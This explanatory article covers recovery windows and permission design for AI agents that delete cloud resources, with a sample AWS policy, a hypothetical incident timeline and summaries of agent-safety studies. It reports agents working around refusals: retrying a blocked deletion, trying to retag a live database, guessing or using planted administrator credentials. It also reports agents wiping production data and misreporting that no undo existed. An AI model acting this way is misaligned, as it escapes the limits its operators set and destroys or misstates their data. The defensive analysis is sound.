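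The two deletions at Railway in April 2026 show how much recovery can depend on public attention. Both used the same request and destroyed the same kind of data. Crane's post about the later one had more than 6.8 million views when ABC reported on it, and Railway's chief executive handled the recovery himself. The thread about the earlier deletion has one reply, which offers no way to recover the data, and Railway's forum software later marked the thread as solved because it was inactive.

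## Recovery windows for agent accounts

When an agent deletes the wrong thing, the outcome depends largely on its identity's permissions, which the customer sets before the agent starts work. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent could use any permission it holds, and to ask how much damage it could do outside its intended job. For recovery windows, this means letting the agent delete resources only in ways that allow them to be recovered.

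### A separate identity

An AI coding assistant on a developer's computer generally uses the developer's credentials, which often carry broad rights. AWS's *Control access to key deletion* explains that any identity with administrator access can already schedule and cancel the deletion of master keys. An agent using an administrator's credentials can do the same, even if nobody considered giving it that power.

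If the agent has its own role, the company can restrict it without restricting the developer, and the log shows which of them sent each request. The rights might be divided like this:

| Service | The agent can | Only a person can |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | Schedule a key's deletion with a 30-day wait, and cancel it | Choose a shorter wait, or delete imported key material |
| S3 with versioning | Delete a file, which adds a delete marker | Delete a specific version, suspend versioning or change expiry rules |
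| Azure Key Vault | Delete and recover a vault | Purge a vault |
| Google Cloud Storage | Delete and restore files | Change the bucket's soft-delete window |
| AWS Secrets Manager | Delete a secret with a recovery window | Delete a secret immediately |
| RDS | Delete test databases | Turn off deletion protection on live databases, or delete snapshots |

A company that writes its own agent can request temporary credentials for each tool, with a session policy that narrows the role's permissions. It can't do this with an off-the-shelf assistant such as Claude Code, so it has to set the limits beforehand. One way is a permission boundary, which caps what a role can do regardless of the policies developers attach later. The cap is useful because, according to AWS, an agent that started with read-only access can gradually accumulate rights to write and delete.

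### A policy for keys and databases

This AWS policy lets an agent schedule a key for deletion only with a 30-day waiting period, and prevents it from turning off deletion protection on any database without a "test" tag.

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Sid": "CleanUp",
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "kms:ListKeys",
        "kms:DescribeKey",
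        "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
        "kms:CancelKeyDeletion",
        "rds:DescribeDBInstances",
        "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
        "rds:DeleteDBInstance"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    },
    {
      "Sid": "ThirtyDayWaitOnly",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
      "Resource": "*",
      "Condition": {
        "NumericLessThan": {
          "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletionPendingWindowInDays": "30"
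        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "KeepDeletionProtection",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "rds:ModifyDBInstance",
        "rds:ModifyDBCluster",
        "rds:AddTagsToResource",
        "rds:RemoveTagsFromResource"
      ],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:rds:*:*:db:*",
        "arn:aws:rds:*:*:cluster:*"
      ],
      "Condition": {
        "StringNotEquals": {
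          "aws:ResourceTag/environment": "test"
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "Sid": "NoPurgeNoBackupsNoSilence",
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": [
        "kms:DeleteImportedKeyMaterial",
        "rds:Delete*Snapshot",
        "rds:Delete*AutomatedBackup",
        "iam:*",
        "cloudtrail:*"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

`ThirtyDayWaitOnly` relies on a condition key, a value from the request that a policy can test. An AWS example denies everyone a waiting period of 21 days or less. The version above denies anything under 30 days, the longest wait KMS accepts. If the agent omits the waiting period, KMS uses 30 days and the request goes through. The agent can safely keep the right to cancel a deletion, because it can reschedule only with another 30-day wait.

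RDS needs a broader rule. AWS's list of conditions that a policy can test on an RDS request includes storage size, database engine and tags, but not deletion protection, so the policy has to deny the whole modify request. It does this for every database without the "test" tag, which protects any database that nobody remembered to tag. The policy also stops the agent from changing tags on those databases, because the agent could otherwise label a live database as a test.

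Most of the denials in the last statement are redundant at first, because AWS already refuses any action that no policy allows. They matter if a colleague later attaches a broader policy to the role.

### A mistaken deletion, call by call

On Monday 7 December 2026, a company asks its agent to remove what is left of a finished trial. The agent wrongly includes `orders-db`, the live order database, and the master key for the invoice archive.

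| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent schedules the key's deletion with a 7-day wait | KMS refuses, because 7 is less than 30 |
| 10:00:04 | The agent repeats the request with 30 days | KMS accepts, the key stops working, and the deletion date is 6 January 2027 |
| 10:00:09 | The agent deletes `orders-db` | RDS refuses, because deletion protection is on |
| 10:00:13 | The agent modifies `orders-db` to turn protection off | RDS refuses, because the database has no "test" tag |
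| 10:00:18 | The agent adds a "test" tag to `orders-db` | RDS refuses for the same reason |
| 10:05 | None | An alarm emails the engineer on call about the key |
| 10:30 | The engineer cancels the key's deletion | KMS returns the key in the disabled state |
| 10:31 | The engineer enables the key | The archive is readable again |

The company loses no data, but it can't read its invoices for 31 minutes. If the engineer had missed the email, the next job to need the key would have failed while most of the 30-day recovery window remained.

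A rule against deleting recently used keys could have prevented the outage. It uses another condition key, `kms:TrailingDaysWithoutKeyUsage`, and AWS gives an example that covers keys used in the past 90 days. With that rule, KMS would have refused the request at 10:00:04, assuming the company had used its archive that autumn. The agent could still delete idle keys, so the email matters most for those.

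The alarm should be in a separate AWS account that the agent can't reach, and the email should go to someone who can cancel the deletion and enable the key. Those permissions are separate from the permission to schedule a deletion, so an on-call engineer may not have them.

### What the policy leaves open

A single permitted request deletes a live database whose deletion protection flag is off. AWS's *rds-instance-deletion-protection-enabled* describes an automatic check that reports such databases whenever their settings change. Adding `rds:DeleteDBInstance` to the third statement as well would be safer, because RDS has no recovery window and no condition key that would force a final snapshot.

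The policy also doesn't govern what an agent does after logging in to the database with a password. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on tasks containing hazards in nine database systems. It compared default accounts with restricted ones, mostly built from the vendors' advice. The restricted accounts generally couldn't drop tables, but they could still delete rows. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the restrictions hardly changed how often agents permanently lost original rows. In a separate test on four relational databases, however, the vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected rows.

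Finally, the policy applies to only one identity, and an agent may find credentials for another, as the PocketOS agent did. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's credential in a database table. Agents with restricted accounts used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but most never came across it. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the credential in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it. Keeping other credentials off the agent's machine is therefore as important as the policy itself.

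The agent's own report is a poor substitute for the email. In at least one in five damaging trials, the report was missing or unusable, usually because the agent ran out of turns before writing one.

### Destructive actions in tests

Kaya and colleagues also measured how often mistakes became permanent with default settings. Agents permanently lost protected rows in none of 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, which amounts to soft delete by default. The researchers tried each recovery seconds after the mistake, so the results don't show what happens when a mistake is noticed late. The 15% figure also overstates the problem, because in over half of all the trials with losses the agent lost only a backup copy of a table, and because the researchers had cleared the MySQL change log, which might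 have helped recovery. Counting only original rows, the highest rate on any system was 11%.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a recreation of the Replit incident in a code repository whose tests ran against the production database. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions where the tests used a temporary database, no production rows disappeared. This is good evidence for giving agents separate identities, because an agent without production credentials couldn't have wiped those rows by running the tests.

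Agents repairing infrastructure seem to do this less often. In *InfraBench* (2026), reviewers flagged three destructive file operations in the action logs of 515 trials. These included deleting the live data of a Cassandra replica and wiping a server to make it rejoin its cluster, both shortcuts for fixing something else. There may have been more, because the review may not have covered every action.

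The rates in these tests range from under 1% to about half, largely because the researchers chose how many hazards the agents would face. None of the tests measures the rate in ordinary work.

### Names and quotas that encourage a purge

An agent that creates and deletes resources all day runs into names reserved by deleted resources sooner than a person does, and purging those resources is often the quickest way to free the names.

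An agent without permission to purge may look for another way to do it. In one task, Kaya and colleagues asked agents to remove a table or its equivalent, which their restricted accounts couldn't do. The agents guessed administrator identities in 127 of 288 trials, and the databases rejected every guess. It is better to remove the reason for the purge. The agent can add the date and a random suffix to each resource name, or work in a separate test account that holds nothing valuable and has short recovery windows.

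Quotas create the same pressure when a service counts deleted resources until their window closes:

- open deletions = deletions per day × window in days

If deleted vaults count toward a 1,000-vault limit throughout a 90-day recovery window, an agent that deletes 50 a day reaches the limit on day 20. A company can avoid this by having the agent reuse one test vault and replace only the secrets in it.

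### 1,400 open deletions

A mistaken deletion can go unnoticed among the many still pending. By the same formula, an agent that makes 200 deletions a day has 1,400 pending at any time with a 7-day window and 6,000 with a 30-day window.

Checking a week's 1,400 deletions at 15 seconds each takes nearly six hours. Checking each day's 200 takes 50 minutes, which few people would keep up for long. An alert on the deletion rate won't catch one wrong deletion among 200, because it doesn't change the rate.

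A program can sort the list by who created each resource, how old it is, and when someone last used it, none of which the agent can alter. If the agent created 196 of the day's 200 resources that morning, a person has to review only four, or 28 over the seven-day window. The company can send an immediate notice for each of those four and a daily summary of the rest. A longer window then gives people more time to recover resources without adding much to what they have to review.

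### Whether an undo leads to more deletions

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search returned one matching reservation but a total count of two, so the agent should have looked at the other one or asked the user. In most tests the action was irreversible. In one variant, with 13 models, the tool's description described the action as reversible, and the agent also had a tool for restoring the record.

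Models that had held back in the irreversible version acted more often when they had an undo. That would be reasonable if they told the user about their doubt while there was still time to reverse the action. But only one of the 12 models that acted did this in more than half of its runs, so users mostly had to discover the problem themselves.

The result comes from one test of older models, and that test didn't involve cloud deletions. The newest Claude and GPT models always opened the second record and never acted when the action was irreversible, but the undo variant didn't include them.

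*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that users have less incentive to monitor an agent if they can have its actions reversed. This is a plausible prediction, not a measured effect.

A window can still be worthwhile if it leads to more mistakes. It reduces permanent losses as long as:

- growth in mistakes × share not recovered < 1

If the window doubles the number of mistaken deletions and people recover 90% of them, permanent losses fall to 20% of what they were without the window (2 × 0.1). If people recover only 40%, losses rise to 120% (2 × 0.6). Outages double in both cases, because even a deletion that someone reverses makes the resource temporarily unavailable.

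### Research on undo for agents

*NaSh* (2025) proposes that every API response include an "undo context" describing how to reverse the request and by when. If one request triggers others, the response gives the earliest deadline. For example, the response to a request to shut down a Google Cloud project could give the seven-day deadline for recovering its storage instead of the 30-day deadline for recovering the project. An agent could then give its user the right deadline, instead of claiming, as Replit's agent did, that no undo existed. The proposal is speculative and depends on providers adopting it.

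Other researchers have built rollback into agent systems. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that returns the agent's working context and environment to an earlier checkpoint and keeps a memory of what went wrong. A related system, DeltaBox, restores the files and processes in an agent's sandbox. Neither restores a deleted cloud volume, because the provider deletes it outside the sandbox. A restored agent could also send the same delete request again.

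STRATUS, a 2025 system for agents that operate clouds, comes closer by enforcing transactional no-regression, which means the system should be able to roll back changes that leave the cloud worse off. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), which maps research in this field, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds. It cites only one study with production evidence for agent applications.

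Undo is rare in research on agents that run continuously. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works and finds that only 27 (6%) include any kind of rollback. Most of those undo changes to the agent's own memory or workflow, and fewer undo an outside effect such as a deletion.

Undoing an agent's change can also erase work done after it. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a test program restored a whole file after an agent's edit and erased a colleague's later changes. Restoring the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit avoided this. Similarly, a company that restores a database to the moment before an agent's mistake can lose orders that customers placed afterwards.

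### Tool marks and identity rules

Many agents reach cloud services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. An MCP server can mark each of its tools as read-only or destructive, and the agent's software can ask a person before using a destructive one. The protocol's specification warns against trusting these marks unless the server is trustworthy.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes, from no change at all to irreversible. They could compare their classes with the servers' own marks for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 (25%). For 20 tools, an agent following the marks would proceed where the researchers' classes call for approval. The marks are not necessarily wrong, because the classes are drafts and a reviewer who checked 148 of them agreed with only half. The marks also can't specify how long a recovery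 window lasts or who can restore the resource.

Some tools can do too many different things for a mark to be informative. AWS runs an MCP server with one tool that can call over 15,000 operations, from reading a file to deleting a database. AWS therefore labels each request that passes through its own MCP servers, and a policy can check for the label, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`. An example policy from AWS lets agents read files in S3 but denies requests to delete the files or their buckets.

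The example's denial leaves a gap if someone copies it to a role with broader rights. It blocks ordinary deletes, which are recoverable in a versioned bucket, but not permanent deletes of a specific version, which need a separate permission. The label also appears only on requests through AWS's managed servers, so the rule doesn't apply when an agent sends a request from the command line, just as Railway's 48-hour window didn't apply to its API.

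Rules for agents can also stop working without anyone noticing. Companies used to block the AWS MCP server by denying the `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` action. AWS says those denials no longer have an effect and that customers have to rewrite them to use the label.

Railway customers can collect changes to a project, review them together, and discard individual ones before any take effect. Railway's MCP server asks the user to log in through a browser and choose which projects the agent can reach, so no long-lived token has to be stored on the disk. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong service, and a token left on the disk for another purpose still works, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

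### Effects a window cannot reverse

An agent's mistakes aren't all deletions. *Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that software can fully reverse from those that people can only make up for, such as sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification, and those that are permanent. A recovery window can restore a deleted resource, but not much else:

| Mistake | What a person can still do | What remains |
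|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a key that the checkout page needs | Cancel the deletion and enable the key | The sales lost in the meantime |
| The agent copies customer records to a public bucket | Delete the bucket | Any copies that strangers downloaded |
| The agent emails customers that their accounts are closed | Send a correction | The first email, and the customers who left |
| The agent creates a far larger database than the job needs | Delete the database | The bill so far |

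The last mistake can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing breaks. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of failures by coding agents, describes an agent that set up an enterprise-tier database for 35 MB of data and wasted $2,400 over six months. To prevent these mistakes, a company has to withhold other permissions, such as those for making a bucket public, emailing customers or creating large databases.
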